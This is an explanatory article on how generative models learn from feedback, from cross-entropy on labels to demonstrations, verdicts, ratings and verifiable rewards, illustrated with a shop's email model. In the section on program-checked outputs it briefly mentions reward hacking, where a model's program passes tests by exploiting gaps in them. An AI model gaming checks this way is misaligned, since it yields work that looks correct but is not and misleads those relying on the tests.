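# Feedback and error correction in generative AI models

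## Learning from a single correct answer

A generative model is a program that produces text, code, images or other content by sampling from probabilities learned from data. Chatbots are the most familiar kind. These models make mistakes, and developers correct them with feedback, which is information about how good an output was or what it should have been. A training procedure uses this information to make small changes to the model.

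Many methods for correcting generative models come from work on classifiers, simpler systems that sort each input into one of a fixed set of categories. A person corrects a classifier by supplying the right category. Correcting a generative model is harder because most requests have many acceptable outputs. For example, two good letters of apology can have almost no sentences in common. Whoever gives the feedback therefore has to decide which outputs are acceptable, how good each one is, and in what respect.

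An online shop might use one model to sort customers' emails into billing, delivery or other, so that the right employee sees each email, and a second model to draft the replies. An email usually belongs in one category, but many different replies to it would be fine. Sorting is the easier problem, and much of its mathematics applies unchanged to models that write.

### One correction, step by step

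A customer writes to the shop, "You charged me twice for delivery." This email is the input. An employee reads it and gives it the label "billing", which will count as the correct answer in training. The model's prediction consists of three probabilities, 0.2 for billing, 0.7 for delivery and 0.1 for other. The word "delivery" presumably raised the probability for delivery, since most emails containing it are about parcels.

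Training on pairs of inputs and labels is called supervised learning. It needs a loss, a number that measures how far a prediction is from the label. The crudest is the 0/1 loss, which is 0 if the model's answer matches the label and 1 if it does not. *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (Barto and Dietterich, 2004) gives it as the usual choice for classification. The model's top answer here is delivery, so the loss is 1. It would also be 1 if the model had given billing 0.49 and delivery 0.5. The 0/1 loss is a sensible way to count mistakes but a poor guide to fixing them, because a slight adjustment to the model usually leaves the loss unchanged. When that happens, a procedure that improves a model by slight adjustments cannot use the loss to choose among them.

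Cross-entropy loss avoids this problem by using the probabilities themselves. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct class, here −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If the model had given billing a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11, and at 0.01 it would be about 4.6.

The probabilities in turn come from scores. The model computes one score per class, which can be any number, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 0.69, 1.95 and 0 become 2, 7 and 1, and so 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If a, b and c are the scores for billing, delivery and other, the loss on a billing email is

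ln(eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ) − a

The slope of this loss with respect to a is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ) − 1, which is 0.2 − 1, or −0.8. The slopes for b and c have no −1 term, so they are 0.7 and 0.1.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a widely used textbook, gives the general form of this calculation. It writes the label as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other, here (1, 0, 0). The slopes on the scores, together called the gradient, are then the prediction minus the label, or (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1). One label is therefore enough for the training program to work out which scores to raise, which to lower and by how much. Training moves each score against its slope, so the billing score rises, the delivery score falls by nearly as much and the score for "other" falls slightly. With a step size of 1, far larger than is usual, the new probabilities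 would be about 0.50, 0.39 and 0.10, and the loss would drop from 1.61 to 0.69.

In practice the program adjusts the weights that produce the scores. In the simplest classifier that Jurafsky and Martin describe, each feature of the email has one weight per class, and the slope for that weight is (prediction minus label) times the feature's value. If the features are word counts, this email strengthens the link from "charged" to the billing class and weakens the link from "delivery" to the delivery class. Weights for words that aren't in the email don't change. The weaker link is unhelpful when the next email really is about a late parcel, and it takes many labelled emails for such adjustments to balance out.

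### The right answer or only a verdict

The employee would have recorded "billing" whatever the model had predicted. Researchers call this instructive feedback, which supplies the output the model should have produced, regardless of what it did produce. If the employee instead only marks the model's answer, "delivery", as wrong, that is evaluative feedback, which judges how good the model's output was without supplying a better one. In the shop, this leaves two possible categories. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020) introduced BANKING77, a real dataset of the same kind with 13,083 customer service queries in 77 categories, where marking an answer wrong leaves 76 possible categories.

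Suppose the model picks its answer at random according to its probabilities and receives a reward, a number that training tries to raise, of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The simplest learning rule multiplies the push towards the chosen answer by the reward. The model picks billing, the right answer, one time in five, and then it gets exactly the push that the label would have given. The other four times the reward is 0 and nothing changes. On average, the verdict gives a fifth of the push that the label gives. This fraction is smallest where the model is most wrong, because there the model hardly ever tries the right answer.

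Reinforcement learning means trying outputs and making the ones with higher reward more likely. Barto and Dietterich, who use the words "instructional" and "selectional" for much the same distinction, illustrate reinforcement learning with a person looking for good mobile phone reception. The signal indicator shows how good the current spot is but not where to go, or even in which direction, so the person has to walk around.

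They argue that this wandering is needed because some properties are intrinsic and others are relative. Being the right name is an intrinsic property of an entry in a telephone directory, so someone looking for "Adam Smith" can stop on reaching it. Being the better of two options is a relative property, so a search has to examine the worse option as well as the better one. The shop's two tasks differ in the same way. Once the employee marks "billing" as correct, the search for a category is over. A draft reply that earns seven points out of ten might be the best the model can do or far from it, and the only way to find out is to try other replies.

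Evaluative feedback is useful because labels are not always available. Barto and Dietterich give the examples of master-level chess and running a national power grid, where few people or none can demonstrate good performance but people can still score an attempt. They also note that any supervised task can become a reinforcement learning task if smaller losses earn larger rewards, though this only makes the task harder. The reverse conversion is generally impossible because a list of scores does not contain the best action. They acknowledge that researchers draw the line between the two kinds of task in different places and that modern algorithms can blur it.

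### From sorting emails to writing them

A model that drafts replies also classifies. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. More precisely, it predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and each prediction is a classification in which every token in the vocabulary is a class. In their example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and has the model predict again from the longer text, until it draws a special token that ends the response.

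Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in a vast body of text, much of it from the web. The label is the token that came next in the text, and the loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a guessing game that goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon, in which a player guesses a text word by word and hears the right word after each miss. Nobody has to write the labels, so the model can receive trillions of corrections. The resulting base model is fluent but unreliable at following requests. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model replied with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

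Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model further on demonstrations, each an example of a valid output for some request, to raise their probability. The loss is the same as before, except that only the response tokens count towards it. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses 9.01 million samples containing 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27.0 billion count towards the loss. Demonstrations are still instructive feedback, even though each is only one of many valid outputs.

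In reinforcement learning the feedback is evaluative: the model writes its own outputs, a person or a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. *Controllable AI* (2026) emphasises that the model then learns from its own attempts instead of from texts that somebody else wrote. Barto and Dietterich illustrate why this matters with a car that learns to steer by copying a good driver. The driver never leaves the road, so the recorded data don't show how to get back onto it, and a single small error can end in a crash. A model that has just written a bad sentence is in a similar position, because it predicts the next sentence from text that includes the bad one.

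After the shop deploys the model, a customer might point out that a reply has the wrong order number. This correction becomes part of the text from which the model predicts, so the next reply may well be right. But the model's weights don't change, and Jurafsky and Martin note that anything learned this way is lost by the next conversation.

Real projects are more complicated than this sequence. *Rufus-Air* has eight stages after pretraining. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

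### Wrong labels and disputed ones

All of this assumes the label is correct. If an employee files the double-charge email under delivery, the gradient becomes (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), and training makes the model's mistake worse. The gradient is even larger when the model is right. Suppose it gives billing 0.9 and the other two classes 0.05 each. A label of "delivery" then produces a loss of about 3.0, nearly twice that of the original error, and nothing in the formula shows that the label is wrong.

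Wrong labels turn up even in the data that researchers use to grade their models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in the test sets of ten popular datasets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and people then checked them.

Other labels are doubtful because the input fits more than one category. *Multi-View Zero-Shot Open Intent Induction from Dialogues* (2023) cites a bank customer who asks to close a savings account and move the remaining balance to a checking account. The message fits two of the dataset's categories, closing an account and transferring funds, but an annotator who may record only one has to omit the other.

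Even subject-matter experts can disagree often. *Retrieval Augmented Generation-Based Incident Resolution Recommendation System for IT Support* (2024) had three of them label 120 support cases, twenty for each of six products, as single-turn or multi-turn, depending roughly on whether one answer would settle the case or a longer exchange was needed. All three chose the same label in 50% of the cases, where choosing at random would have produced agreement in 25%. Agreement ranged from 15% for the hardest product to 80% for the easiest, though these figures are rough because each rests on only twenty cases. The experts also judged the link offered as a solution in 59 cases that all three had labeled single-turn, and they were unanimous in 67% of them. The paper attributes the disagreement to the fact that more than one link can solve the same problem, so two annotators can disagree without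 either being wrong.

Low agreement could still result from carelessness. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates annotation errors, which come from sloppiness, misread instructions or technical faults, from human label variation, which comes from real ambiguity in the task or differences between people. Several findings suggest that human label variation is substantial. The best evidence comes from a task in which annotators judge whether one statement follows from another. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that disagreement on this task persists as more ratings are collected, unlike disagreement caused by random slips. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) applied a related check to 225 items with five labels each, and its results on disagreement remained stable when any one vote was removed. In a case study in *From Ground Truth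 to Measurement* (2026), certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed or consistently disagreed, which suggests settled differences in how they read the material.

The usual remedy for both problems is to have several people label each item and keep the majority's answer. This works well for slips. If each annotator independently mislabels 10% of clear emails, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8% of them with three annotators and 0.9% with five. Voting doesn't help if everyone has misread the same line of the instructions, because their errors are then not independent.

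Suppose an email reads "My parcel never came and I want my money back," and 60% of careful readers would file it under delivery and 40% under billing. With three annotators, the majority chooses billing about 35% of the time, so near-identical emails end up with opposite labels. With 101 annotators, the majority chooses delivery almost every time. The extra votes give a more precise estimate of the split, but they don't show that the people who chose billing made a mistake. Recording only the winning label discards that estimate, and training on that label pushes the model's probability of delivery towards 1, as if the email were clear.

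One alternative is to use the split as the label, (0.4, 0.6, 0). The gradient is still prediction minus label, so if a model predicted 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, training would slightly raise the billing score and lower the other two until the prediction matched the readers' split. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) tested such soft labels on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Classifiers fine-tuned on the spread of human answers had lower cross-entropy on new images than classifiers fine-tuned on single labels, even though the new images had single labels themselves.

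Datasets vary a good deal in how often they need this. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used people's answers to calculate how uncertain the label was for each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. More than 80% scored below 0.1, so one label describes most of them well. The shop could also reduce the ambiguity itself, by allowing two labels on an email or by adopting a rule that refund requests always go to billing. These fixes are possible because the shop can list all three of its categories, but it has no list of all the acceptable replies to an email.

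## Learning when many outputs are correct

The shop can define a correct reply to an email without listing every acceptable one. Each input has a set of all its valid outputs, and the model's output is correct if it belongs to that set. The error rate is the probability that the output falls outside the set. Sorting emails is the special case in which every set has one member.

*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of how many examples a learner needs under this definition. The learner has to produce one member of the set and gets no extra credit for knowing the others. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same goal and notes that the set can be large. Completely correct solutions to an International Mathematical Olympiad problem can differ in approach, detail, word choice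 and even spacing, and any one of them earns full marks.

Sometimes the valid outputs all give the same answer in different words. If a parcel is due on Tuesday and a customer asks when it will arrive, "It should reach you on Tuesday" and "Expect it Tuesday" are both fine, and any reply that says Wednesday is wrong. Once somebody has picked out the day from the reply, checking it is as easy as checking a label.

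In other tasks, the valid outputs are different solutions to the same problem. Two programs that calculate postage may use different methods, a theorem may have several proofs, and a chess position may have several winning moves. These tasks have no single answer to pick out and compare, but people can check a program by running it on test cases or a proof by reading it line by line.

An apology to an angry customer is harder to check because its quality is a matter of degree, and readers will disagree about what counts as adequate. Joshi and colleagues allow for degrees of quality by letting the reward for an output be any number from 0 to 1. The shop could instead set a threshold and treat every apology above it as valid, but then an adequate apology would count the same as an excellent one. Many real replies combine a refund amount that has one right value, a choice of remedies, and a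 tone that could be better or worse.

### What one demonstration does to the alternatives

Suppose the model is about to answer the customer who paid twice for delivery. It gives a probability of 0.45 to opening with "Sorry", 0.45 to "Thank you" and 0.10 to something rude. For simplicity, treat each opening as a single token. An employee has written a demonstration that begins with "Sorry".

Supervised fine-tuning treats the demonstrated token as a label, which *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) calls the target. Here the target is (1, 0, 0), and the gradient is the prediction minus the target, or (−0.55, 0.45, 0.10). Training raises the score for "Sorry" by 0.55 and lowers the score for "Thank you" by 0.45 and for the rude opening by only 0.10.

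Training therefore pushes the valid alternative down four and a half times as hard as the rude one. *Rethinking Structured Generation* (2026) proves that, with a single reference output, the slope of the loss on any other candidate's score equals that candidate's probability, whether or not the candidate is valid. The more probability a model already gives a valid alternative, the harder training pushes it down. With a step size of 1, the three probabilities become about 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08. The rude opening is now a little less likely, but it has gone from less than a quarter as likely as "Thank you" to almost a third as likely.

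More demonstrations can correct this. Suppose half of the employees' replies to such emails open with "Sorry" and half with "Thank you". The two gradients are (−0.55, 0.45, 0.10) and (0.45, −0.55, 0.10), and their average is (−0.05, −0.05, 0.10). Training now raises both valid openings by 0.05 and lowers the rude one by 0.10, and continues until the valid openings approach 0.5 each and the rude one approaches 0. The arithmetic is the same as for the email that readers split between delivery and billing, although those readers disagreed about the right category and here both openings are right.

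When several outputs are valid, a model has to divide probability among them. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (2026) gives the example of the German "Ich fange an", which the training data might translate as both "I will begin" and "I will start". If the two translations are equally common, a perfectly trained model gives "begin" and "start" 0.5 each. A model that couldn't distinguish a right word from a wrong one might also give them 0.5 each, so a low probability is poor evidence that an output is bad. A reply with twenty places where two wordings are equally good has more than a million valid versions, and a model that treats them all equally gives each a probability of less than one in a million.

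Label smoothing, a common technique that moves a little of the target probability from the demonstrated token to all the others, doesn't solve the problem. If the shop spread a tenth of the target evenly over the three openings, training on the "Sorry" demonstration would still push "Thank you" down by about 0.42 and the rude opening by about 0.07. Smoothing also gives these two openings the same target, although only "Thank you" is acceptable. *Sigmoid Head* also considers an output function that gives each token its own yes-or-no probability, so that valid tokens need not compete for probability. They still end up sharing it, because each training sample marks one token as right and every other token as wrong.

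Fine-tuning also trains the model to match how often employees use each wording, which may not matter. If nine employees in ten open with "Sorry" and the tenth uses another, equally good opening, training moves the model towards probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two openings. The shop only needs acceptable replies, and a model that always opened with "Sorry" would provide them, though with less variety.

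### When the likeliest model is wrong

Minimising cross-entropy on demonstrations is equivalent to maximum likelihood, which picks the model from a given class that gives the demonstrations the highest probability. Joshi and colleagues ask when this leads to valid outputs, and their answer depends on the assumptions made.

One can assume that the class is small and contains a model that writes just as the employees do. Maximum likelihood then works well. If the employees' replies are always valid and the shop has 1,000 candidate models and 10,000 demonstrations, the bound Joshi and colleagues prove implies an error rate of at most about 0.7%, with 99% confidence.

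The alternative is to assume only that the rule for correctness is simple, meaning that the true rule belongs to a small class of candidates. The employees may choose among the valid replies in any way they like. Joshi and colleagues think this is more realistic, because describing what makes a mathematical solution correct is easier than describing how particular students write. They also show that this assumption is the weaker of the two when every demonstration is valid. However, maximum likelihood can fail under this assumption.

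In the counterexample, two sets of valid answers share one member. For example, either of two refund rules might apply to an email. The card rule allows ten replies. Nine promise a refund to the customer's card, and one is neutral, "We are looking into this." The credit rule allows eleven replies, ten that promise store credit and the same neutral one. The credit rule is the true one, and the employee always sends the neutral reply.

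Each rule has a candidate model that chooses evenly among the replies valid under that rule. The card model gives the neutral reply a probability of 1/10, and the credit model gives it 1/11. If all 100 demonstrations show the neutral reply, they are about 13,800 times (1.1¹⁰⁰) as likely under the card model. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the card model, and nine out of ten of its replies promise a refund that the shop won't pay. More demonstrations widen the gap in likelihood. If the card and credit rules allowed 1,000 and 1,001 replies, the selected model's accuracy would be 0.1%.

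The failure depends on which models are in the class. Neither candidate behaves like the employee, who sends the neutral reply every time. A third candidate that always sent the neutral reply would give every demonstration a probability of 1, so maximum likelihood would choose it.

Maximum likelihood can still fail when the class is enlarged to include every model whose outputs are all valid under at least one of the rules, as a second counterexample from Joshi and colleagues shows. Each question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under one rule only 0 is valid, and under the other both are. The first rule is the correct one, so every demonstration shows 0. Suppose a model answers 0 to the questions in its training data and 1 to all others. It fits the demonstrations perfectly, and it belongs to the class because all its answers are valid under the second rule. With 100,000 equally common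 questions and 1,000 demonstrations, it is right at most 1% of the time. A model that always answers 0 is never wrong, but both models have the same likelihood, so maximum likelihood could select either one.

Joshi and colleagues propose a different learner, which works with the candidate rules directly. It gives every rule a weight of 1 and then takes the training questions one at a time. It scores each possible answer by adding up the weights of the rules that allow it, then outputs the answer with the highest total. Next it sees the demonstration, but it never finds out whether its own answer was valid. It discards every rule that doesn't allow the demonstration, doubles the weight of every rule that allows the demonstration but not its own answer, and leaves the other weights unchanged.

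For the refund email, the neutral reply has a total weight of 2 and every other reply has a total weight of 1, so the learner sends the neutral reply from the start.

The doubling protects against mistakes that the learner can't see. The rules supporting the learner's answer had at least as much total weight as those supporting the demonstrated one, so doubling adds no more weight than discarding removes, and the total never grows. The true rule always survives, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed the starting total, which equals the number of rules. With 1,000 rules, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however many valid answers each question has. In the worst case, a plain majority vote among the surviving rules makes at least 499 mistakes.

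The drawback is that a straightforward implementation requires a lot of computation. It needs a weight for every rule, and a network with N 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2³²ᴺ rules. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version for fine-tuning language models as an open problem.

The guarantee also weakens if the employees make mistakes. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) gives an example with two answers, only one of which is valid. Suppose the employee picks the valid one 52% of the time. To come within one percentage point of the employee's success rate, a learner must work out which answer is slightly more common, which takes on the order of 1/0.01², or 10,000, demonstrations. If the learner may return both answers and gets credit for the better one, it doesn't need to work out which is more common. Chakraborty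 and Ma prove that in general, allowing two or more answers reduces the worst-case requirement from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall. Here that would mean 100 demonstrations instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The shop could benefit from showing an employee two drafts, provided the employee can tell which is better.

### When a verdict is worth more than a demonstration

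For sorting emails, a label was always at least as informative as a verdict of right or wrong. Hanneke and colleagues show that a verdict can be more informative than a label when several outputs are valid. They compare three kinds of feedback. Full-set feedback reveals every valid output for an input. Under bandit feedback, which is evaluative, the learner proposes one output and finds out only whether it is valid. A demonstration, which is instructive, reveals one valid output chosen by someone else.

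The main example has three labels, which could be three replies: pass the email to a colleague, offer a refund, or offer store credit. The shop's policy either allows or forbids handovers. If it allows them, passing the email on is always valid, and so is either a refund or store credit, but not both. Which of those two is valid varies from email to email with no pattern. If the policy forbids handovers, a refund and store credit are both always valid.

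The model can learn this from one verdict. It passes a single email to a colleague, and an employee says whether that was acceptable. If it was, the model can pass on every later email and never be wrong. Otherwise, it can always offer a refund.

Demonstrations may never show whether the shop allows handovers. Suppose the employee never passes an email on and always sends whichever of refund and credit would be valid if handovers were allowed. That reply is also valid if handovers are forbidden, so the demonstrations look the same either way. If the chance that the shop forbids handovers is 1/3, then passing on an email that wasn't in the training data is wrong with probability 1/3. A refund is wrong only if handovers are allowed and the email is a credit email, which also has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. A credit is wrong with the same probability. Whatever the model sends, it has a 1/3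 chance of being wrong on a new email.

This doesn't contradict Joshi and colleagues' guarantee, which depends on the number of candidate rules. If refund or credit can be valid in any pattern across n different emails, there are 2ⁿ + 1 rules, and the guarantee allows about n mistakes, or one per email, which is no better than memorising an answer for each email.

Hanneke and colleagues also find the exact condition for learning from demonstrations, assuming that every demonstration is valid. If the demonstrations are all valid under two different rules, the data can't separate the rules, so the learner needs outputs that are valid under both. Whether learning is possible then depends on whether these overlaps are themselves learnable. In the example, the only reply valid under both policies is the choice between refund and credit, which follows no pattern, so nobody can predict it for a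 new email. If no input has more than ℓ valid outputs, it is enough to consider the overlaps of up to ℓ + 1 rules. This is because, when a collection of sets has no member common to all of them, each member of any one set is missing from some other set. That one set, together with one such other set for each of its members, makes at most ℓ + 1 sets that already have nothing in common.

Even when learning from demonstrations is possible, it can require many more examples than learning from full sets of valid outputs. The number of examples grows roughly as 1/ε with full sets, where ε is now the permitted error rate, but can grow as 1/ε^ℓ with demonstrations, where ℓ is the maximum number of valid outputs per input. At that rate, halving the error rate requires eight times as many demonstrations if ℓ is three and 1,024 times as many if ℓ is ten.

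A version of their construction with two replies, A and B, shows why learning from demonstrations can take so many examples. Suppose each email concerns one of 100 products and comes from one of 100 countries. For each of the 10,000 combinations, a coin toss has picked one reply that is certainly valid, and the employee always demonstrates that one. The other reply is also valid unless it is A and the email concerns one particular product, or it is B and the email comes from one particular country. The model doesn't know which product or country this is, and the demonstrations never reveal it. On a new combination, each reply has a 1 in 200 chance of being invalid, and the model can get well below that error rate only by collecting demonstrations for most of the 10,000 combinations. If it instead saw every valid reply to each email, it could normally identify both exceptions within a few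 hundred emails, because any email with only one valid reply reveals one of them.

Worst-case results like these are a poor guide to how many demonstrations a large neural network needs. Hanneke and colleagues choose the hardest class of rules for a given level of complexity, and note that some equally complex classes need only about 1/ε demonstrations. Real refund policies usually have reasons behind them, which a pretrained model may pick up from a handful of cases. A team of several employees would probably pass on an email sooner or later. The counterexamples to maximum likelihood likewise concern exact maximisers over specially constructed classes. A network that starts from pretraining and stops before it fits the data perfectly differs from both models in those examples. But the results also don't show that fine-tuning a large network avoids these failures. A demonstration alone doesn't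 show whether a different output would have been valid, so a model has to get that information elsewhere.

### Recognising valid outputs and producing them

Verdicts require someone or something that can tell valid outputs from invalid ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a link between this task and a model's own error rate. They divide all plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then they define a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of its test cases are valid outputs, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are errors picked evenly from E. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task. An output counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as "invalid" otherwise. The bound is

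error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the outputs above the threshold and those outputs' share of the training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after pretraining, because otherwise scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the cross-entropy loss.

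The proof splits twice the misclassification rate into two parts: the fraction of errors above the threshold and the share of the training data below it. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the first part is at most the probability that the model produces one of these errors. The second part differs by at most δ from the model's probability of producing an output below the threshold. Valid outputs account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and errors account for the rest. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

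"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its main example. When asked for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Since 364 of the dates are wrong, the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the classifier calls them all invalid. It misclassifies only the true date, but that date makes up half of the test cases, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, very close to the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

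Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many such facts a model will get wrong. The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many more never appear, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The bound is most useful when errors far outnumber valid outputs, as they do with dates. If a prompt has nearly as many valid responses as plausible errors, |V|/|E| is close to 1 and the bound is almost uninformative. The bound also constrains only models with a small δ. A model can avoid errors by giving up calibration and answering "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, although tests that award no points for that answer discourage this.

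When a model is trained on demonstrations, cross-entropy rewards it for matching the distribution of the training data. A model that matches this distribution approximately, with a small δ, will produce errors wherever it can't tell valid outputs from invalid ones. Joshi and colleagues cite this work to support their view that training should aim directly at valid outputs.

### Why overlap with a reference misleads

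Developers often have one reference text for each input and want to measure errors automatically. One shortcut is to score an output by how closely it resembles the reference. ROUGE-L, a widely used metric of this kind, finds the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

Suppose the reference reply is "We have refunded the second delivery charge," and a metric scores other replies by how many words they share with it in the same order. One model writes, "We have not refunded the second delivery charge." This matches all seven words of the reference, and seven of the reply's own eight words. The score balances these two shares and comes to about 0.93 out of 1. Another model writes, "Your money is on its way back," which scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference, so the false reply gets the higher score.

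Comparing an output with a single reference answer can work tolerably when all valid outputs are similar, as with a short factual answer. As valid outputs become more numerous and varied, similarity to one of them becomes a weaker test of whether an output is valid. BERTScore, a metric that compares numerical representations of the words' meanings, can match synonyms, but it can't identify a valid reply that offers a different remedy from the reference.

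Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, tested such metrics as rewards. They used reinforcement learning to train two small open models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on open-ended questions and instructions whose answers averaged 185 words. GPT-4 then rated the results from 1 to 5.

| Reward used in training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
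|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| PrefBERT, trained on rated answers | 3.74 | 3.98 |

Training on either similarity metric made both models worse, as did supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers, which led to ratings of 2.57 for the smaller model and 2.59 for the larger. The fine-tuning result is hard to interpret because many of the references were Reddit posts or passages from web documents, and GPT-4 may have rated that style poorly. Li and colleagues also warn that AI judges tend to favour longer answers.

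A reference can still be useful when many outputs are correct. Li and colleagues built PrefBERT, a small scoring model that compares each output with a reference. They trained it on about 19,000 answers with quality ratings, so it could learn which differences from the reference make an answer worse.

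## Pass marks, scores and comparisons

A demonstration gives the model one valid output but no information about other outputs. To get that information, developers collect judgements of the model's own outputs. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) and a later survey, *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), sort feedback by its form. The table draws on both.

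| Form | What it reveals | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | One valid output in full | Somebody has to be able to write it and take the time |
| Pass mark | Whether this output is acceptable | Little, and sometimes a program can do it, but it gives no reason |
| Rating | How good this output is on a scale | People use scales differently, and similar outputs get the same score |
| Comparison or ranking | Which output is better | Quick for two outputs, tiring for many |
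| Critique | What is wrong or how to improve it | Slow to write, and hard to turn into a training signal |
| Edit | Which words to change, and to what | Somebody has to be able to repair the output |
| Mark on a step | Where the work went wrong | A separate judgement for every step |
| Implicit feedback | What users did after reading the output | Almost nothing, but its meaning is often unclear |

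Most large training projects rely mainly on comparisons of two outputs, which are easy to collect. The 2026 survey tested how much richer forms of feedback add, using HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several annotators chose between the same two responses, scored the strength of their preference and explained it in words. One annotator's choice carried most of the information needed to predict the majority's choice, and the score and explanation added little. This is unsurprising, since the prediction target was itself a choice. The explanations were more useful for predicting how strongly the annotator felt. They supplied about 0.89 bits of information (one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question), but almost none when the researchers shuffled them among annotators.

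### Learning from a reward

The simplest way to use pass marks is to keep the outputs that passed and fine-tune the model on them as if they were demonstrations. OpenAI trained an early model, text-davinci-002, partly on its own top-rated outputs. Fernandes and colleagues point out that this method throws away whatever the model could have learned from the failed outputs.

Reinforcement learning can use the failures too. Suppose the model drafts four replies to the customer who paid twice for delivery. An employee passes two of them, which earn a reward of 1, and fails the other two, which earn 0. If training multiplied the push towards each reply by its reward, the failed replies would have no effect. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.5 first gives +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Training now makes both valid replies likelier and both invalid ones less likely. In general, the weights move along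 the average of

(reward − mean reward) × slope of ln p(reply)

where p(reply) is the probability that the model gives the reply, and the slope is taken with respect to the weights.

The two valid replies can be quite different. In the earlier example, "Sorry" and "Thank you" each had a probability of 0.45 and a rude opening had 0.10, and a demonstration of "Sorry" pushed "Thank you" down. With pass marks, the average push on each opening's score is its probability times how far its reward is above or below the model's average reward of 0.9. Both valid openings get a push of +0.045, and the rude one gets −0.09.

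If all four replies score alike, subtracting the mean leaves four zeros and the model learns nothing. This happens often when a task is very easy or very hard for the model. With eight attempts per task, a model that succeeds half the time gets eight identical results on fewer than 1% of tasks. That share rises to 43% at a 90% success rate and 92% at a 99% success rate. In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) had a model attempt each of 5,000 mathematics problems eight times. They kept only the 2,069 problems on which some attempts succeeded and others failed.

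Ratings work the same way and can separate replies that would all have passed. Scores of 7, 5, 5 and 3 become +2, 0, 0 and −2. But scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1 become +1, 0, 0 and −1, so training also makes the best of four poor replies more likely. If an employee accidentally gives one of four equally good replies a 6 instead of a 7, training makes that reply less likely.

### Where a program can check the output

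Eight attempts at each of 5,000 problems make 40,000 solutions to mark. This is practical in mathematics because a program can compare each final answer with the correct one. Researchers call rewards based on such checks verifiable. Programs can also run code on test cases, check a formal proof, or check that a reply stays under 100 words. For an agent, a model that takes actions through other software, a program can check whether the actions had the intended result. The shop could automatically compare a reply's order number and refund amount with its records and check whether the model entered the refund, but it has no such check for whether an apology sounds sincere.

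Passing a check does not always mean the work is good. A program can pass its tests by exploiting a gap in them, which is one kind of reward hacking. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* also cites research in which scores rose even when the rewards used in training were unrelated to correctness. Other research it cites suggests that training made a model use reasoning it was already capable of, without adding new abilities.

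People disagree about how much the lack of automatic checks holds models back. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. He says the common argument that AI is improving only where answers are easy to check mistakes weaker performance for slower improvement. He also thinks that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect how fast AI transforms society to depend more on human and organisational change than on capabilities.

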